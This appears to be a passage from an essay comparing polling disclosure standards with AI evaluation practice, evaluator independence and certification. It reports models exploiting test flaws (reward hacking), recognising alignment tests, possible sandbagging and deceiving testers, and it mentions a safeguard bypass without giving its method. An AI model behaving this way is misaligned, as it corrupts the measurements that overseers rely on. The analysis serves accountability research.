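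Like AAPOR's disclosure rules, STREAM covers the reporting of results, not the quality of the work. It covers only benchmarks, apart from preliminary guidance on uplift studies, which measure how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task.

NIST's draft guidance of January 2026 covers automated benchmarks on any subject, from choosing a test to reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. The Box Commons, a little-known group, urged NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to address readers without technical training and tests used for certification. NIST has since moved on to other kinds of evaluation, most recently uplift studies, in its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

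OpenAI, whose models outsiders test, asks evaluators in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) to state which of three claims they are testing: that a model can do something, that its safeguards hold, or that one model outperforms another. The right set-up depends on the claim. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should give it the best tools they can. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both, and choose the tools in advance.

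OpenAI also wants reports to describe the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and any checks for problems that could distort the score. Its list does not include who paid for the evaluation. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how others test its models.

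In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. Much of it is about record-keeping. Under the guide, evaluators should keep full logs of what the model did and how any judge model graded it, and record the model version, the company that hosted the model and every relevant setting.

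The Network also recommends dividing the questions into three sets before starting: two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompts, and 20% to 30% for the final score. This prevents evaluators from tuning a prompt on the same questions they use for the final score, but it makes the score less precise. Suppose an evaluator splits 200 questions into 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. If the model scores 80%, the margin of error is 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 points if all 200 questions were used for the score. A report that mentioned only the 200 questions would make the score look twice as precise as it is.

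The proposals are least useful for tests of values. OpenAI leaves open how to test what a model tends to do, and the Network's guide excludes such tests, along with tests of safeguards and agents. Yet value tests are often the most sensitive to wording, so their readers especially need to see the exact prompts. The Network plans more guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

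### Who checks the reports

AAPOR investigates complaints, and every two years it reviews two reports from each member of its Transparency Initiative. None of the four proposals includes a similar system. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that third parties use their checklist to grade model reports, and illustrate this with a made-up example.

Software can do some of this checking. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers, runs a public tool that collects results from many sources and rates their documentation. A benchmark gets a higher completeness score if its creators describe its purpose, scoring rules and limitations. An individual result gets a better rating if the evaluator reports details such as the harness and the maximum length of the model's answers. Like the Roper Center's transparency scores, these ratings measure only disclosure.

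McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a reason to demand openness about AI tests. But a checklist would not expose a company that falsified its answers, just as AAPOR's rules would not expose a pollster who invented interviews. To detect the falsification, someone would have to inspect the company's logs or repeat the test.

### Polling items and AI items

Canada's AI safety institute lists its own minimum disclosures in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department ISED. The list includes conflicts of interest, which are missing from both OpenAI's list and STREAM's checklist. Evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge whether it might have biased the results.

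This table compares the main items in AAPOR's 2026 code with the closest items in the AI proposals, including the Canadian one.

| Item | Opinion poll | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Who paid for the poll and who conducted it | Who ran the test and their ties to the developer |
| Exact wording | Every question reported, with its answer options and instructions | The prompts and the judge's instructions, or a sample item if the others are hazardous |
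| Sampling frame | The population, the list of people and whether the draw was random | The skill the tasks represent, their number and their origin |
| Dates | When the interviews took place | The exact model version, and the age of the test questions |
| Weighting | How the pollster calculated the weights | How the evaluator combined attempts and tasks into one score |
| Precision | The margin of error, and whether it allows for weighting | A confidence interval and the number of runs |
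| Missing answers | What happened to each person in the sample, on request | How many tasks the model refused |
| Grading | The number of people who coded the content and how well they agreed | The type of grader and its agreement with other graders |
| Limitations | A statement that the poll has errors nobody can measure | Known weaknesses, and where the result may not apply |
| Harness | No equivalent | The tools and control software |
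| Token budget | No equivalent | How much text the model could process, and how many attempts it had |
| Elicitation | No equivalent | What the evaluator did to draw out the model's best performance |
| Safeguards | No equivalent | Which protections were active during the test |
| Contamination | No equivalent | Whether the model could have seen the tasks or answers before |
| Reward hacking | No equivalent | How many successes came from exploiting a flaw in the test |
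| Evaluation awareness | No equivalent | Signs that the model recognised the test |

Of the items pollsters disclose, the sampling frame has the weakest match in AI evaluation. There is no list of all possible tasks to draw from, so an evaluator can usually only describe the chosen tasks and explain why they seem representative. Weighting also works differently than in polling, because no census shows how much of a programmer's work each type of task makes up.

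A harness can give a model new abilities, unlike a pollster's choice between telephone and online interviews. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better in simulated cyberattacks when its harness kept important information from earlier steps as the task grew longer. A reader who didn't know about this feature could underestimate what the model can do with it or overestimate what the model can do without it.

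Evidence of evaluation awareness can change how readers interpret a reassuring score. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered nearly every question correctly, so it did not appear to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these cases, its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in a control condition. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the situation was real.

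### Two cases where definitions matter

*EvalCards* (2025), another proposed format for evaluation reports, argues that missing conventions can cause confusion even when everyone acts in good faith. Its example is nineteenth-century chemists, who wrote conflicting formulas for the same compound because they had not agreed on atomic weights. Two recent AI results show why evaluators need agreed definitions as well as disclosure.

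METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed at a given rate. Task length is how long the task would take a person. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but people who reviewed its successful attempts found that it had sometimes exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting these attempts as successes.

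The drop is so large because success rates can fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 65% of six-hour tasks and 50% of 13-hour tasks, so its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 13 hours. If reviewers find that 15 percentage points of each rate came from exploits, the corrected rates are 50% and 35%, and the time horizon falls to six hours.

Evaluators could also treat exploits in a third way. Imagine 100 attempts with 50 honest successes, 20 exploits and 30 failures:

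exploits count as successes: 70 / 100 = 70%

exploits count as failures: 50 / 100 = 50%

exploits left out: 50 / 80 = 63%

The 50% figure might underestimate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. But counting exploits as successes rewards cheating. As with AAPOR's response rates, each calculation has a use, but readers need to know which one was used. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

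The other case concerns the token budget, which is the limit evaluators usually set on how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can process on a task. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even the higher score understated what the models could do.

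The 59% figure needs a definition, because OpenAI does not say whether it is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If a model had started at 20%, a relative increase of 59% would take it to about 32%, while an increase of 59 points would take it to 79%.

No single budget is right for every purpose. A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how it performs at an affordable price, while a government worried about foreign spies needs to know what it can do with a very large budget. OpenAI suggests that evaluators also report the expected cost of each success:

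expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker can expect to spend $2,000 per success. A more elaborate method that costs $2,500 per attempt and succeeds half the time would cost $5,000 per success. The first method would therefore be cheaper for an attacker who can keep trying, despite its much lower success rate.

Evaluators testing safeguards face the same choice, because a determined attacker may do much more than type a clever request. The UK institute's experts found a way to bypass GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided. They used Codex to build a harness that automatically reused the method throughout a conversation. Testing only simple prompts could have made the safeguards look much stronger.

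### A sheet for an invented test

A disclosure sheet need not be long. This one describes an invented test of whether a model can break into a company's computer network.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | An estimate of what the model can do with good tools. The evaluator decided in advance that a score below 5% would rule out a serious threat. |
| Evaluator | An independent laboratory. The model's developer paid for the test. |
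| Model | Model X, version 3.1, tested from 2 to 13 March with its safeguards turned off |
| Tasks | 80 simulated networks, designed by security professionals and not drawn at random. The laboratory has published one harmless example. |
| Harness | A command line and standard security software, with no internet access |
| Budget | 20 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task |
| Elicitation | The laboratory adjusted the prompts and tools on 200 other tasks. |
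| Scoring | A program checks whether the model has copied a hidden file. People reviewed every apparent success. |
| Outcomes | 400 attempts: 100 successes, 20 exploits, 12 refusals and 268 other failures |
| Result | 25%, with exploits and refusals counted as failures |
| Precision | Plus or minus 7.7 points for similar tasks |
| Validity checks | The model could not reproduce details of the tasks from memory. It mentioned being tested in 36 attempts. |
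| Limitations | The networks had no human defenders. Scores were still rising at the highest budget. |
| Withheld | The other 79 tasks and the methods of attack. A government institute has seen them and confirms that this description is accurate. |

Readers who disagree with the laboratory's choices can recalculate the score from the list of outcomes. It would be 30% if exploits counted as successes, or 26% if refusals were left out. The pollster's formula would give a margin of 4.2 points for 400 attempts, but it assumes the attempts are independent, and the five attempts at each task are not. The wider margin treats each task's average as one observation and assumes a standard deviation of 35 points among these averages.

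### What evaluators should withhold

Pollsters can usually publish a questionnaire without doing any harm. AI evaluators sometimes cannot, because their questions might help an attacker, or might end up in a later model's training data and spoil the test. ISED wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default but to consider withholding three things:

- questions and answers with dangerous content, such as how to make a weapon
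- methods of getting past a model's safeguards
- test questions that developers could use to train their models

It suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get a description of the dangerous questions, how the evaluators wrote and checked them, and perhaps some harmless examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more, under suitable controls. Developers may need full details of any weaknesses to fix them. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that an independent body review the sensitive details and that the model report include a statement from that body.

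The argument for secrecy is strongest for dangerous content, because readers could misuse it. Contamination is a weaker reason for permanent secrecy, because evaluators could publish their questions once they stop using them. Similarly, AAPOR's code lets pollsters keep a dataset private for up to a year while they analyse it.

Keeping some questions private also lets evaluators check for contamination. Suppose an evaluator publishes a random 500 of a test's 1,000 questions. If a model later scores 88% on the public half and 78% on the private half, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is 4.6 points, so the model has probably benefited from seeing the public questions. If the evaluator had kept only 50 questions private, the margin would be 11.7 points, and the same gap could be due to chance. ISED reports that evaluators still disagree about how much to keep private. It argues that they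 need to withhold a large share, since developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

Some evaluators withhold all their questions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with safety results for dozens of models, publishes its scores and methods but keeps its test items private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text.

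Secret questions make it much harder for outsiders to check construct validity. If a test of dangerous biology knowledge mostly contains facts from school textbooks, nobody can tell without reading the questions. An evaluator could also avoid publishing an embarrassing detail by calling it hazardous, much as Frank Luntz and Strategic Vision told AAPOR that their information was proprietary. An outside reviewer makes this harder, but readers then have to trust the reviewer.

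The case for withholding dangerous questions does not justify keeping the rules of testing secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a company that follows the framework has agreed to do.

### How far disclosure makes scores comparable

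Disclosure mostly helps readers see when two scores are not comparable. Suppose one evaluator reports that a model succeeds on 30% of tasks and another reports 45%. The first discloses that it used a budget of 10 million tokens and counted exploits as failures, while the second discloses that it used 100 million and counted them as successes. Readers can then see that these differences may explain the whole gap, but not whether they do.

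Full logs from both evaluators would help more. A third team could use them to grade every attempt by the same rule, much as the British inquiry of 2015 applied the same weights to nine pollsters' data. The team could also check which of the second evaluator's successes came within the first 10 million tokens. But if the evaluators used different harnesses or tasks, someone would have to run the tests again. When METR added tasks and changed its software, it retested models under the new conditions so that it could compare their results.

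The Network's guide says that evaluators comparing models should always grade them the same way, even when the prompts and settings differ. Evaluators could also report two scores, one from a standard set-up for comparison and one from the best set-up they can find. This would cost more, but it would keep readers from confusing a fair comparison with an estimate of the most a model can do.

Standard set-ups have drawbacks too. ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage developers to game the tests or discourage better methods. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's draft framework of August 2026 helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one test for everyone. A hospital may learn more from a test designed around its own patients, but the result will be harder to compare with another hospital's.

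Even when two models take the same fully disclosed test, their scores may not show which is better. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83% on 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. A second model that gets 87% may be no better, because the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

A precise score can also mislead if its name is vague. Gray Swan gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 1.4% on a test of safeguards against chemical misuse, meaning that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past them. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. A headline calling the safeguards "98.6% effective" would be accurate for one attempt but would mislead readers about the risk from a persistent attacker.

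Readers may also need to know how a developer trained the model, which most of these lists do not cover. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. If it has, two evaluators could fully disclose their methods, get the same excellent score and both be wrong about how the model would behave outside the tests. Cotra also argues that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

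## 2025 to 2026: who evaluates the evaluators

The public rarely sees how a company trained a model or what its unreleased models can do, so it depends on outside evaluators who can see these things. Since late 2025, a group of evaluators has written minimum conditions for their work, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let some of them work inside the companies. But the companies still choose their evaluators and can have confidential evidence removed from the published reports. European officials, accountants and researchers have proposed ways for someone else to check the evaluators.

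### The AI Evaluator Forum

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations, is the nearest counterpart to AAPOR in AI evaluation. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Other members include METR and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology.

In December 2025 the Forum published the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about their own work. AAPOR's code mainly covers what researchers must publish, while AEF-1 also covers the terms an evaluator should accept from a developer, since outsiders usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

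In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter on how this should work. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access to a developer's models and staff close to an employee's. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, asked companies to meet five conditions:

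- **Independence:** the company does not own or govern the evaluator, does no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
- **Several evaluators:** they have different expertise and can tell the public where they disagree.
- **Openness:** evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can redact only for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy, and only for a limited time.
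- **Protection from retaliation:** an unflattering report does not lead to a lawsuit or the loss of funding.
- **Access:** evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see.

The signatories wanted conditions like these to be "enforced", but the Forum has no power to make a company accept them. AAPOR had the same problem with pollsters who never joined.

### How SecureBio applies AEF-1

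SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it meets the conditions. It tests a model in a form as close as possible to the public version, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. If a protected model refuses all 200 questions in a test about dangerous viruses, the evaluator learns that the safeguards held, but not whether the model knows answers that an attacker could use after getting past them.

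The developer can refuse to provide the unprotected version. If SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

SecureBio asks the developer to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts payment that depends on the results. It chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes the report itself. In its reports, SecureBio states which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and how long it had access to the model.

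Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information. They may not have a result removed just because it makes the model look bad. This rule is hard to apply when a fact is both confidential and embarrassing, such as a training method that made a model more deceptive. SecureBio therefore also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions, so readers at least know when important evidence is missing.

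SecureBio has added its own rules. It keeps one set of tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those than on the tasks it has shared. Developers get only summary scores on the private tasks, so they cannot train a model to fix particular wrong answers. When SecureBio can safely publish its findings, it releases its own report alongside the developer's, which makes it harder for the developer to quote the findings out of context.

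### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information could help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine this information privately and tell the public what they conclude.

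Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require certain redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it cannot veto METR's published conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

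METR's two reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November, are a useful test of how candid an evaluator can be under such terms. Both concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models do much of its research could develop more dangerous models faster than it can prepare for them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's August 2026 report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had a right to redact, but METR was still able to publish this unwelcome judgement.

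However, readers can check very little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

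The missing evidence is especially important because much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic could, without publishing its secrets, let a second evaluator examine the same evidence independently and report whether it agreed. The Forum's letter recommends several evaluators partly so that the public can learn about such disagreements.

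### Four evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 that his company would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). But the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

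Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, to find out how well the company's own tests detect problems such as deception. The main terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part.
- Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
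- OpenAI pays for computing power but does not pay Transluce or its staff.
- OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

The ban on publishing results about internal models could hide the most important findings. Suppose Transluce found that a released model deceived its testers in 1% of trials, while a more capable internal model did so in 10%. Transluce would be allowed to publish only the 1% figure. The board's committee would see both figures, and the public would have to rely on it to act on the higher one.

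Apollo Research has more time, as six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

There is a reasonable case for this restriction, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then say publicly that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

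METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, whereas Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this kind of work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to independent oversight. He welcomed the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

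Greater access would not guarantee better evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An evaluator with full access could still run a badly designed test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### Money, jobs and future invitations

Links to the AI industry may also affect whether people trust evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces connections between AI companies, members of the Forum and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. Wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund these charities, which help to create evaluators. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The head of Guidelight, for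 example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and later ran a charity's AI programme. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust a similar arrangement for judging oil companies.

These links do not show that any evaluation was biased. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned at AI companies, so evaluators would struggle to hire only people without such ties. Bak-Coleman is partly concerned about appearances. He applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less.

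Transluce publishes more about its income than most critics could find out for themselves. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from unconditional donations from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees, and 6% came from similar donations by OpenAI employees. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, and it had done no paid evaluations by early November 2026.

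Even so, Transluce would have lost nearly a third of its income if the Anthropic employees had stopped giving. The figures may also understate its dependence on AI wealth, because they include only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. The 32% would not include a founder who had left Anthropic but kept a large shareholding, or an outside investor.

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1. He responded with a list of its loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). One is that AEF-1's checklist asks whether an evaluator's staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant.

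Someone who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at the company, but METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR was not hiding it. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, which should cover job talks. The Forum could close this loophole by adding questions about recent jobs and pending offers.

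Disclosure would not remove the person's reason to please a future employer. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant commercial tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An AI evaluator could let someone with a job offer explain the technical evidence but not help decide the conclusion.

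Another loophole is that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not explicitly bar a competitor from doing so. A competitor with that control could benefit from a harsh report. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

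The hardest problem is that evaluators want developers to invite them back. If a developer invites an evaluator back after each assessment with probability p, and stops for good the first time it does not, the evaluator can expect this many further assessments:

expected further assessments = p / (1 − p)

An evaluator with a 90% chance of being rehired after each evaluation can expect an average of nine more. If a reputation for criticism lowers the chance to 60%, the average falls to 1.5. The potential loss of work puts pressure on the evaluator even if nobody at the company makes a threat, and a checklist would not detect that pressure.

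The Forum's letter asks for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after a critical report. These measures would help evaluators keep operating after losing a developer's goodwill, but would not restore their access. To remove the pressure on evaluators, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator or guarantee its access for several years.

### Who could recognise an evaluator

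In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord agreeing to use independent auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

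Several existing and proposed schemes could fill it:

| Scheme | Who checks whom | Standard | If they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluators check themselves | The Forum's minimum conditions | Critics can point it out |
| EU scoring system (planned) | The EU's AI Office scores outside evaluators | Qualifications and independence | Their results would probably count for less |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification bodies check companies, and UKAS plans to accredit those bodies | How a company manages its AI work | The company gets no certificate |
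| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Auditors examine a company's controls, and technical testers examine its AI agents | Accounting-profession criteria and AIUC-1 | The company gets no AIUC-1 certificate |
| Independent verification organisations (proposed) | Private assessors check models | Specific claims or requirements | The model gets no certificate |

Only the EU's planned system would have a public authority judge whether evaluators are competent and independent. EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks from those models, including through outside evaluations. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, presented its ideas to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. It wants evaluators to know the subject, have the necessary testing skills and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, according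 to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The experts generally liked the proposal but asked for clearer rules on how to score financial and managerial independence. If the AI Office averages the scores, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for skill and 4 for independence would get the same 6.5 as one with 5 and 8, though the first may be too close to the developer to trust and the second may miss serious faults. Separate minimum scores for skill and independence would prevent a high score in one from offsetting a failing score in the other.

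The EU could also reduce evaluators' dependence on developers' invitations. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, commented on draft rules about the European Commission's powers to evaluate models. The draft rules cover access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and to everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission would have a legal right to this access, so a developer could not end it over a report it disliked.

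American proposals are more varied. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several approaches in state laws, federal bills and industry plans. Some would create a market of private assessors, often called independent verification organisations, that certify models against specific claims. Others would assign testing to a single independent body, or have a government agency approve models before release. NIST already tests models on data their developers have not seen, but these tests measure the models rather than the competence of other evaluators.

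A legal requirement for audits can achieve little if legislators define it badly. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI tools used in hiring, but it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Some proposals focus on who pays evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests a pooled fund that AI companies would pay into. The plan is modeled on TÜV, the German inspection associations that began by checking steam boilers. With a pooled fund, an evaluator would not lose a company's fee by writing a critical report about it. But companies could still influence evaluators collectively if they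 controlled the fund's board.

Researchers have also proposed four "AI assurance levels" to show how thorough an audit was. The lowest is a time-limited system audit, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditors. The levels describe how strong the evidence is, not how safe the model is. Auditors working at the highest level could still conclude that a model is dangerous, so a company that advertised only the level would mislead its customers.

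### Is measurement good enough to certify?

The case for certifying evaluators now is that people already rely on AI evaluations, whether or not anyone has checked the evaluators. AI companies mostly test their own models or choose the firms that do, and customers cannot easily tell a careful evaluator from a careless one. The Tech Policy Press proposal argues that countries should create trusted inspectors before the first disaster. Certifiers could also improve the standards as they discovered which rules were unclear.

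Even if certifiers don't agree on the best way to test a model, they can also check whether an evaluator kept full records, disclosed its funding and reported every test it ran. ISO 20252 audits of survey firms work in a similar way.

The case against certification is that a certificate suggests more knowledge than evaluators have. Building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want is "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and experts disagree about which risks matter most. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported similar doubts about the science, as well as questions about evaluators' independence. Certifying a weak test could make it harder to replace, because companies that had passed would have a reason to defend it.

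AI companies would also strongly influence what the certificate required. Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that these companies help design and market the evaluations governments may use to regulate them. A standard can look like a neutral measurement even when the companies it applies to helped decide what it measures.

Uncertain scores would be a practical problem for any certificate with a pass mark. In the earlier example of a test with 1,000 items, the standard error was about 3.1 points with one judge model and 1.9 with three. Suppose a certificate requires at least 90% of a model's answers to be safe, and the true figure for one model is 88%. The model should fail, but these are its chances of passing:

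one judge: 26%

three judges: 14%

If developers could choose their certifier, the problem would get worse. Suppose the developer hires three certifiers, each of which uses a different single judge, and publishes only the best result. The chance that at least one of them passes the model is:

1 − (1 − 0.26)³ = 59%

A model that should fail would therefore be more likely than not to get a certificate, even if every certifier did honest work. To prevent this, certifiers would have to register each test before starting it and publish failures as well as passes.

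Certificates for AI systems can also go out of date quickly. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a system that passed last month may behave differently today, because developers update their models and the same input can produce different outputs. Under the joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 scheme, testers repeat the technical tests every quarter. If a company released a new version every month, quarterly tests would cover only one version in three. A certificate should therefore name the exact version tested and expire when the developer makes a significant change.

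An accreditor could test evaluators more directly by giving them a model with planted faults and counting how many they found. This would measure skill without forcing everyone to use the same method. But an evaluator that found 16 of 20 faults would score 80% with a margin of error of about 17.5 points, so the test could identify very poor evaluators but not rank good ones. It would also show little about their ability to find faults that nobody had thought to plant.

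On balance, the evidence supports certifying narrow claims, such as that an evaluator was financially independent, kept complete records or tested a particular version of a model against a stated list of attacks. It does not yet support certifying that a model is safe or politically neutral, because evaluators still disagree about what those words mean and changing the judge can change the result.

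Even a narrow certificate will change behaviour only if violations have consequences. An evaluator that breaks AEF-1 risks public criticism, but AAPOR's censure did little harm to Frank Luntz. The evaluator would have more to lose if regulators refused to accept its reports, or if insurers and large customers stopped relying on them. The accreditor would then need a fair appeals process, because withdrawing recognition could put a small evaluator out of business.

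## Where the analogy with polling fails

An election shows everyone how far off the final polls were, on a date fixed in advance and without a professional body having to arrange it. There may never be a comparable result to check a safety score against. AI developers can also train a model to do well on a test, decide who gets to test the model, and replace it within months. A wrong safety finding could also do far more damage than a wrong poll. Some polling methods still work under these conditions, but others depend on things that AI evaluation lacks.

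### Elections as an outside check

An election is a good check on polls because pollsters have no control over it. Officials count the votes, anyone can see the result, and pollsters cannot choose a different result to be judged against. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. No official will ever count the dangerous answers, so if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the company may never find out.

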